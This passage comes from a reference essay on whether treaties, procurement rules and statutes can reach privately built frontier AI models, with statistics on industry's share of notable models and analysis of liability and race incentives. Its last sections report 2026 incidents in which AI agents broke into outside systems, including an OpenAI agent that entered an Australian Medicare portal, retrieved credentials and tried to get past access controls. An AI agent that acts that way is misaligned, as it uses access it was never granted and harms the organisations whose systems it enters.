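# Can state-directed AI governance reach privately developed frontier systems?

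## Frontier systems, and the difference between rules for states and rules for companies

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, or a product built on one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate software, whereas older AI programs did one job each. Private companies build nearly all of these systems. Governments have responded with treaties, declarations, purchasing rules, statutes and export controls, some of which place duties on the companies and some on governments themselves. Whether a duty on a government can change what a company does with its model depends partly on how such models come into use, because a rule that applies at one step can miss what happens at another.

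### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose system into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, producing a "base model" with broad but unrefined abilities. Training compute is the number of calculations in such a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and several laws use it as a threshold for deciding which models to cover. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few organisations try.

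During post-training, developers repeatedly adjust and test the model until it meets their specification. Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into computer networks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks. The *Report* describes these practices as largely voluntary but notes that a few legal regimes are beginning to require parts of them. It also warns that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in the real world.

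Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Many models are used this way before the public hears of them. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic gave its staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last part of its training. Internal versions can also differ from what customers get. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read proprietary code or launch training runs. In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that certain unreleased models might never be released, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

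Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model used for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. If a reporting duty used the narrower definition, it could lapse on the day a model goes on sale, even though the company might still be using that model to write the code that trains its successor.

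Companies release models in two main ways. A company can sell access as a service, keeping the model on servers it controls while customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The company can then watch for misuse, block a customer, change the model or withdraw it. Or the company can publish the model's trained parameters, its "weights", for anyone to download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can reverse an open-weight release. The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, users can remove its safeguards, and a fix helps only if the people running copies install it. This account of the drawbacks does not come from opponents of open release. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company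 Z.AI, releases open models itself, and the document includes a long argument for their benefits.

After a developer trains and releases a model, another company, the deployer, often puts it to use. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model is a deployer, while OpenAI is both because it runs ChatGPT on models it trained. A rule that applied only to deployers would cover the bank but not the training of the model it uses.

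Developers make the decisions about a frontier model until its release. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that private firms decide among themselves what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days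 before using newly trained models to research later ones.

Anthropic's chief executive presented all this as the company's own choice, and said he would extend the training delay if progress on safety disappointed him. The company could also have chosen not to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the changes, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing, but requiring it or a less willing competitor to hold a model back takes a rule that somebody can enforce against a company.

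### Who owes the duty

Treaties and declarations place their duties on states. In the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law but, as Chesterman notes, only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. A second group of rules governs which AI systems public bodies such as ministries, hospitals and armies may buy, and how their staff may use them. Both kinds of rules are state-directed because the duty falls on government. A company-directed rule is a statute, licence condition or order that the company itself must obey.

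Take an invented rule, "test for dangerous capabilities before release". A drafter could write it for any of the three.

| Who owes the duty | Wording | If a company releases a model without testing it |
|---|---|---|
| States | "Each party shall take measures to ensure that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release." | The company has not broken the treaty. Its government may have, if it joined and took no adequate measures. |
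| Public bodies | "No agency may buy or use a frontier model unless its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities before release." | The company has not broken the rule. An agency that buys or uses the model anyway has. |
| Companies | "A developer shall test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release." | The company has broken the law. |

In a treaty, a duty to "take measures" is weaker than a duty to "ensure". A government that passed a sensible law and paid for inspectors may have met the weaker duty even though one developer evaded them. If the text is a political declaration instead, the government has broken a promise without breaking the law.

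The purchasing version gives a developer that wants the contract a financial reason to test. If the contract contains a testing clause, a developer that signs it owes that duty to its customer. A developer that earns its revenue elsewhere can ignore the requirement. The company version doesn't guarantee much on its own either, because it leaves open which tests count and who checks them. All three versions apply to "release", so a company that uses an untested model only among its own staff doesn't break any of them.

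A duty on a state can still lead to a binding duty on a company. This usually happens through national implementation, in which the state turns its treaty duty into domestic law for the people and companies under its authority. In the invented case, a parliament would pass a statute requiring developers to test, name an agency to supervise them, and give that agency powers to inspect and punish. The treaty would still bind only the state, but a developer that skipped the tests would be breaking the statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private factories in this way. Some constitutions also let courts apply treaties directly, though wording such as "each party shall take measures" gives a judge little basis for ruling against a company.

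Whether a treaty between states affects a frontier developer therefore depends largely on whether the developer's home state, the country where it is based and whose courts and agencies can act on it directly, has joined the treaty, passed a law to implement it and enforced that law. Fifty countries without a frontier developer could fully implement a testing treaty without changing a single frontier training run, though they might still affect what companies sell in their markets. Enforcement can fail even where the rule exists. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to Chesterman, the next administration declined to enforce the wider rule that contained them and moved to rescind it. Those controls did not implement a treaty, but a government could also decline to enforce or move to rescind a domestic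 law that does.

### Four questions about reach

To compare instruments as different as a treaty and a chip embargo, it helps to put the same questions to each. "Reach", in the sense used here, is this reference's own test and not a legal term. It consists of four questions:

1. Does the instrument bind the company?
2. Can an authority learn what the company has built?
3. Can the authority order a change or impose a penalty?
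4. Does all this apply before harm occurs?

The answers for the same law can differ from one step to the next, so it can do well on one question and badly on the others.

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, passes the first question because it obliges large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models. A voluntary commitment, which no law obliges a company to keep, fails it however faithfully the company keeps the commitment. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The executive order behind the request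 invited companies to submit models voluntarily, so a company that declined would have broken no law, even though the reported arrangement resembles a licence. Other laws fall between these cases because their coverage is disputed. Pistillo treats whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment as an open question, with serious arguments on each side.

On the second question, Kwon and Casper compare frontier AI with nuclear power. Inspectors from the US nuclear regulator work on site at nuclear facilities and have real-time access to monitoring data, which is a clear pass. Frontier models inside a company are closer to a fail, because regulators have no reliable way to establish independently which internal systems exist or what they can do. SB 53 helps a little by requiring confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but it doesn't require the underlying test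 data and has no mechanism for independent verification, so the authority learns what the company chooses to include. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further and given outside evaluators what Johnson reports as "employee-like access". Good evaluators may well learn more that way than a regulator does from a quarterly summary, but voluntary access does not pass, because no authority can insist on it.

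A government can know about a model and still lack powers of correction. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had caused alarm. But the government had "no specific authority" to block deployment, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. This case therefore fails the third question, whether or not Anthropic complied. US export controls on advanced chips pass it, because a seller that needs a licence cannot lawfully ship without one. That duty falls on the exporter, not on the foreign developer waiting for the chips, so the answer to the first question depends on which company is being considered.

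The fourth concerns timing. Drug companies in the United States must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, so the regulator can examine a drug before patients outside the trials take it. A duty to report accidents is not enough by itself. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, which may help prevent later incidents but cannot prevent the first.

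How early regulators must act depends on how the company uses the model. If it sells access as a paid service, an order issued after release can still cut off access and limit the damage. If it publishes the weights, an order to withhold the model can work only before publication. If it uses the model internally, even a check just before release may come months too late. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper found that its enforcement provisions apply only once a system goes to outside users, so a company could run a dangerous model internally indefinitely without facing a penalty under the bill.

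## How the industry share of notable models is estimated

Companies alone made 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, or 87 of the 95 covered by the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Of the other eight, companies and universities made five together, universities made one, and other bodies made two.

The figure gives a rough idea of how much AI development a rule written only for public bodies would leave out. Stanford HAI took the models from Epoch AI, a research institute whose public database of machine-learning models goes back to 1950, and used a copy dated 12 February 2026. Other publications, such as Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, use the same database, so a matching number there is not an independent estimate. The share depends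 on how Epoch decides which models are notable and who made them.

### How Epoch chooses and sorts models

Most models in the database are not notable. Of the 3,731 in Epoch AI's guide to its records, 1,128 (30%) are. To get into the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation and a component that learns, and somebody must actually have trained it. A theoretical paper without a trained model stays out even if it is historically important. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

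- more than 5,000 citations;
- training compute that cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as this in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The cost threshold rises with the spending of the richest developers. OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). If the most expensive model cost $100 million, one per cent of that is $1 million, so both parts of the rule require at least $1 million. If it cost $500 million, a new model would have to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost.

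To count a model as state of the art, Epoch needs good reason to believe it was the best in existence at some task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a top score on a recognised benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a peer-reviewed paper behind it. Staff can also accept other evidence, as they did when they listed GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, based on comparisons using a weather database that is not a formal benchmark.

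Epoch finds candidate models through a weekly automated Google search, and its staff also follow the news, benchmark results, literature reviews and the releases of leading AI companies. They usually add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and worse for specialised fields such as audio. The list is therefore more likely to include a large company's chatbot than a university's audio model when Stanford HAI copies it.

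Epoch then sorts each model by where its authors work. A model counts as industry if they work for private-sector organisations, as academia if they work at universities, and as a collaboration if at least 30% come from each side. If a paper has three university authors and seven company authors, for example, its model is a collaboration. With two university authors and eight company authors, the university share is below 30%, so the model apparently counts as industry.

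This rule may explain a mismatch in the 2025 figures. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation credits Tsinghua University with four notable models, the University of Illinois with three, and two Hong Kong-linked academic institutions with one each. That makes nine credits, but academia and the collaborations together account for only six models. Either some models involved more than one university, or some that count as industry had a minority of university authors. The 30% rule also requires a list of authors, which Epoch has for only 73% of the models in its database. For the others, the category presumably depends on the organisation that announced the model.

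### How far the share could move

How much a mistake affects the industry share depends on the kind of mistake. Here are some possible changes to the 2025 count and the share each would produce.

| Change | Calculation | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 of 95 | 91.6% |
| Count the five collaborations as industry | 92 of 95 | 96.8% |
| Remove 55 company models | 32 of 40 | 80.0% |
| Add 14 non-industry models that Epoch missed | 87 of 109 | 79.8% |
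| Add 79 non-industry models that Epoch missed | 87 of 174 | 50.0% |

The cost criterion may inflate industry's share, because it can admit a model solely for costing millions of dollars to train, and companies can spend that much far more easily than universities. Stanford HAI doesn't report how many of the 87 company models qualified on cost alone. But even if 55 did, and Epoch removed them all while keeping every non-industry model, industry's share would still be 80%. A preference for expensive models is also only a minor flaw when the aim is to find frontier systems, since the most capable general-purpose models are expensive to train.

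Models missing from the count could distort the estimate more. Only eight of the 95 came from outside industry or from collaborations, so adding 14 more of these would lower industry's share to 80%.

The count probably omits some notable models, especially from universities. A model published at the start of 2025 had little more than 13 months to collect 5,000 citations before Stanford HAI took its copy of Epoch AI's data, and universities do best on citations. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), academia produced 42 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, and industry alone produced seven. Epoch updates its citation counts every month and adds older models that it newly identifies as notable, so the academic total for 2025 may well rise. Epoch's staff can also use their discretion to judge a model notable, which could raise or lower industry's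 share. Epoch's example is a model that offers the best value for money on an important task without having the highest score.

### What happened to the counts for earlier years

Stanford HAI has published similar counts in earlier editions, so readers can see how much the counts change after publication. The totals for past years come from its charts of how developers released their models and may not exactly match its other totals.

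| Edition | Year of the models | Notable models | Industry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | at least 87 | 51 (at most 59%) |
| 2025 | 2023 | 105 | about 60% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 61 | 55 (90.2%) |
| 2026 | 2023 | 119 | no figure given |
| 2026 | 2024 | 98 | no figure given |
| 2026 | 2025 | 95 | 87 (91.6%) |

Industry's measured share rose by 30 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off, but some of that rise probably comes from the timing of the count. Stanford HAI copied Epoch's data for its 2025 edition on 17 March 2025, when models from 2023 had had a year longer than those from 2024 to gather citations. By then, Epoch had identified no academic models from 2024 as notable. Stanford HAI warned readers to interpret that zero with caution, because academic work often takes years to gain recognition.

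Epoch AI also changed its rules at some point. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion, while the current documentation sets it at 5,000 and includes training cost. Both changes should raise industry's share. It is unclear when they took effect, because Epoch AI's change log lists neither and an answer on its website still gives the threshold as 1,000. But Stanford HAI calculated the 60% for 2023 and the 90% for 2024 from the same copy of the database, so a rule change between editions can't explain the gap between them unless Epoch AI applied the new rules only to newer models.

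The estimated industry share also depends on which list of models is used. For 2023, Stanford HAI also used a separate database of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Industry made 108 of the 149 foundation models released that year, or 72.5%, compared with at most 59% of the notable models in the same edition. Foundation models are closer to what governments mean by frontier AI, so the share of notable models probably understated how far companies already dominated frontier development.

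Epoch's count of notable models for 2024 grew from 61 in March 2025 to 98 in February 2026. Many of the additions were apparently Chinese. The 2025 edition credited China with 15 notable models in 2024. The 2026 edition credits it with 30 in 2025 and reports that releases fell from the previous year in every major region. If both statements are correct, China's revised total for 2024 must be at least 31, more than double the original. Comparing the two editions' figures would therefore suggest that Chinese output doubled in 2025, when it fell on the revised data.

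Stanford HAI doesn't give a figure for the revised 2024 industry share. If the original 55 company models are still on the list, the share could be from 56%, if none of the 37 additions came from companies alone, to 94%, if all of them did. The upper part of that range is more likely, because companies make most of the notable models that Epoch finds and because the 2023 share barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions while the list grew.

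Suppose the list for 2025 eventually grows in the same proportion, by 58 models to 153. Industry's share would drop to 80% only if about 23 of the added models came from outside industry or from collaborations. Even if all 58 did, industry would still have 87 of the 153, or 57%. It is therefore safe to conclude that companies make most notable models. The estimate that they make more than nine in ten is good for now, but Epoch's later additions could lower it.

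### Notable models and frontier models

Stanford HAI writes on the summary page for its *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) that industry produced over 90% of "notable frontier models". The underlying count covers notable models, a much larger group than frontier models. Besides chatbots, Epoch's notable models include GraphCast, which forecasts weather, and AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems. Neither is a general-purpose system, so neither is a frontier system in the usual sense.

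Epoch labels some models as frontier models based on their training compute, but its pages give different cut-offs. The guide to its records includes models that were among the five largest at the time of release, and flags 138 of them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the ten largest. Epoch "clarified" the definition in May 2025, but its change log doesn't give a number. With either cut-off, frontier models are a small fraction of notable models.

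The largest models are also hard to rank when their developers keep the details secret. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, so Epoch AI has to estimate. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it worked backwards from benchmark scores to a likely amount of training compute. Epoch rates an estimate as "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of three, and "speculative" if it could be out by a factor of 30. If one model's estimate is twice another's, the model with the lower estimate could easily have used more compute.

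Neither organisation gives an industry share for frontier models alone, but that share is probably higher than 91.6%. In Stanford HAI's data, the models trained with the most compute come from industry, and the 2024 edition concluded that rising costs had "effectively excluded" universities from building leading foundation models.

Training compute is only a stand-in for capability, though. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection of training data. The industry share of notable models doesn't measure capability or use, because it counts every model on the list equally.

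### Who owns the computers

Ownership of the hardware used to train AI models is another indicator of industry's position. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on large groups of AI chips at single sites, including only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies owned just under 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest belonged to mixed projects.

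In June 2023 the most powerful system in the data was still Frontier, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A year later it was a Meta system, and by March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. *GPU Clusters*, by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reports that in May 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of Colossus's performance.

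The 80% figure should be treated with more caution than the share of models, because the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Strictly, they show only that companies own at least 8–16% of that capacity, which is 80% of the part the researchers could see. The claim that companies own 80% of all capacity assumes that the rest is similar. Pilz and colleagues believe it broadly is, though they warn that adding a single system can shift the distribution. They captured about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. If anything, they expect their data to understate the shift towards company ownership, because governments publish more about their machines. That seems reasonable for civilian laboratories but less so for intelligence agencies.

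A machine's owner and its user can also be different organizations. Public bodies can rent capacity from cloud companies, and AI developers often do. For part of a planned site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner but notes that Oracle leases the computers to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI. A government looking for the company that controls the model would find OpenAI, but Oracle or Microsoft might be the one able to switch off the hardware.

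The 91.6% figure doesn't account for secret models. Epoch requires reliable documentation, so its list would not include a classified military model or a model that a company uses internally and has never announced. Counting hidden government models would lower the industry share, while counting hidden company models would raise it. The hardware data provide some evidence about secret government models. To train one at the frontier of early 2025, a government would have needed a system like Colossus, which required as much power as 250,000 US households, or time on a company's machines. No public-sector system of that size appears in the data. This makes a secret government lead at that time less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the data miss so much computing capacity.

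### Which companies, and which states

The "industry" label indicates where a model's authors work, but very little about who owns or funds their employer. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes Metabrain, from Saudi Aramco, an oil company that the Saudi state controls. Epoch's documentation has no category for state-owned companies. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI used a government category for state-affiliated research institutes, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, so models in either category can have state backing. The industry label also doesn't reflect the Chinese state's influence over private firms such as Alibaba.

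Epoch also doesn't account for public funding when it classifies models. It uses only the authors' affiliations, so a model that a company trained largely with public money would still count as industry. Pilz and colleagues, by contrast, classified a private supercomputer project as mixed if a government had paid for more than a quarter of it.

The 91.6% share also doesn't show how few companies are involved, since it would be the same whether the 87 models came from 87 companies or from one. OpenAI made 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together is 44% of the list. With Anthropic's seven and xAI's five, five companies made 54 of the 95, or 57%. These counts partly reflect how often a company releases models. Epoch prefers to list only the version of a model that used the most compute, but it includes other versions if they are notable in their own right. OpenAI's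 19 models against Anthropic's seven therefore don't mean that OpenAI was nearly three times as far ahead or as dangerous. The concentration helps regulators, because five large companies are easier to supervise than 87 would be.

The models are also concentrated by country. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. A model counts for every country where an author's institution is based, so a few may appear twice. Even allowing for this overlap, developers in the United States and China made roughly five in every six notable models, and only those two countries' governments can act on most of them directly as home states.

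## Why company control of frontier models matters for risk

People who worry about company control of frontier AI usually make two claims. One is that the models are private, so the people who decide how to build and use them answer to owners and boards, not voters. The other is that only a few companies make them. Either claim could be true without the other. If a hundred small firms trained frontier models, all the models would be private, but no single firm would have much power over a government. If one public laboratory trained them all, development would be fully concentrated even though no company was involved.

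The two claims also imply different dangers. Private ownership helps explain why a developer might neglect harm to strangers or keep quiet about a model's faults. The small number of developers helps explain why one developer's mistake can affect so many people, and why a government might hesitate to confront a company its economy depends on. A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Breaking up a large developer would reduce its political influence but add competitors to the race, while merging all the developers would end the race but give one group of managers enormous power.

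### What companies decide and what outsiders can see

Developers choose a model's safeguards and decide whether and when to release it. Stix and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will first be used inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do part of their job helps the company build the next model faster. A company that is ahead might then sell less access to its best models to protect its lead. Their April 2025 argument was a forecast, and they acknowledged that the public knew little about internal use.

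The developer also knows much more about a model than anyone who might regulate it. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, the software a developer uses to turn data into a model, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Without the code, outside researchers struggle to reproduce a company's results or check its safety claims. Publishing the code would also help competitors, but a regulator could ask to see it in confidence, so an authority may be able to see more than these figures suggest.

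A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, including disclosure about training data, risk tests and a model's effects after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a model might score well on a test partly because it was trained on the answers.

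The 18-point fall overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to meet. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores in 2025, including Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

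IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so companies with low scores are partly choosing to disclose less. IBM and the other two companies in the top three sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers insist on knowing what they are buying, though the index doesn't test that explanation.

### Who pays for an accident

A company may have to compensate the people it harms, but it can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $1 trillion. Delaying the release to add safeguards would remove the risk and cost the company $2 billion. These numbers are invented.

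A 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm to others is an expected harm of $10 billion, so for society the $2 billion delay is well worth its cost. But if the company has assets of $50 billion, it can lose at most $50 billion in an accident, and its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It therefore saves $1.5 billion on average by taking the risk.

| Company's assets | Chance that a court makes it pay after an accident | Company's expected loss | Is a $2 billion delay worthwhile for the company? |
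|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $0.5 billion | No |
| $200 billion | 100% | $2 billion | It breaks even |
| $500 billion | 100% | $5 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion | 25% | $1.25 billion | No |

A richer company has more to lose, so it is more careful. In this respect, it may help that a few very valuable companies dominate frontier AI. But assets only encourage caution if victims can win in court, and someone harmed by a cyberattack may struggle to prove which model was responsible. Compensation also wouldn't matter if an accident destroyed the courts or killed everyone.

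The example applies mainly to rare and very large harms. If the accident cost $1 billion, any of these companies could pay for it in full. Companies also receive only part of the benefit from their models. If a delay keeps a useful medical model from patients, the patients bear most of the harm. A company that considers only its own profits could therefore release a model too slowly.

Executives have reasons beyond profit to avoid a catastrophe, since it would harm them and their families too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His company continues to build frontier models, perhaps partly because of what he expects other companies to do if it stops.

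### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

Suppose two companies with $500 billion in assets each are about to release equally risky models, and courts would always make them pay for harm their models cause. If only one company delays, customers worth $5 billion move to the other. The table shows the first company's expected cost, including the delay, its liability and any customers it gains or loses.

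| | Its rival delays | Its rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The company delays | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| The company releases | $0 | $5 billion |

The company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Its rival faces the same costs, so both release and lose $5 billion each, although they would lose only $2 billion each if both delayed. Both companies could therefore benefit from a rule that forced them to wait. This result depends on customers switching to the company that releases sooner. If no customers switched, delaying would cost each company $2 billion and releasing would cost it $5 billion, so both would delay without a rule.

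Anthropic's policy on pauses is a real example of this pressure. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The original pledge had applied whether or not a rival could take Anthropic's customers, and the company withdrew it for the case in which a rival could.

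A sensible argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take over the frontier, and the world could be no safer. But any developer can make that argument about its rivals, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Under the new policy, Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing but still can, as it showed in November when it delayed training its next model.

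### When AI agents entered other people's systems

The incidents of 2026 offer a test of these mechanisms. Several developers found that their AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks by operating software themselves, had entered outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing.

| Developer | Whose systems | When | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
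| OpenAI | Services Australia, a government agency | 18 June | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July |

The details of the Anthropic case come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Google may have had a similar incident. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, mentions that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, but gives few details.

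In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI later let outsiders investigate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had taken part.

The Australian case has the fullest public record. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicines, entered a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, intended only for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, and that Richard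 Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI emailed the government 84 days after the access, counting from the prime minister's date of 18 June. Documents that a minister later tabled in parliament put the access early on 19 June, Australian time, which makes it 83 days. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for most of that period. Its staff found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack and had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws its timeline from those documents. Counting from 18 June, 55 days passed before the company is known to have noticed the access, and another 29 before it told the government. OpenAI says it waited those 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating first, but it accepts that it should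 have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman hadn't mentioned the access.

OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia saw it the next afternoon and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A government that wants prompt warnings from developers therefore needs someone ready to receive them and pass them on. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems had failed to detect the access in June, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

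OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepted that its models had accessed government sites without authorisation. IT-Online's summary of the apology lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Marles had said on 24 September that the agents' dealings with three other public bodies appeared "entirely normal". Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It was also unclear whether the agents should have been able to obtain some of the information they took from another, the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth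 government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared for the company and apologised; Sam Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic told the same hearing that its models had made no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, basing this assurance on its reading of its own transcripts.

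The case is strong evidence that developers decide alone how to run their models and know more about them than governments do. OpenAI ran an experimental model with reduced safeguards, and the Australian government found out only because the company told it. The case is weaker evidence about who pays for the damage. Australia had to fund its own investigation, but the damage was small compared with OpenAI's wealth, so the case didn't test whether a developer could cover a larger loss. The published record doesn't show that competition caused the access or the late warning. Carelessness would explain the access just as well, and a wish to have all the facts first would explain the delay.

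### Chesterman's argument about power

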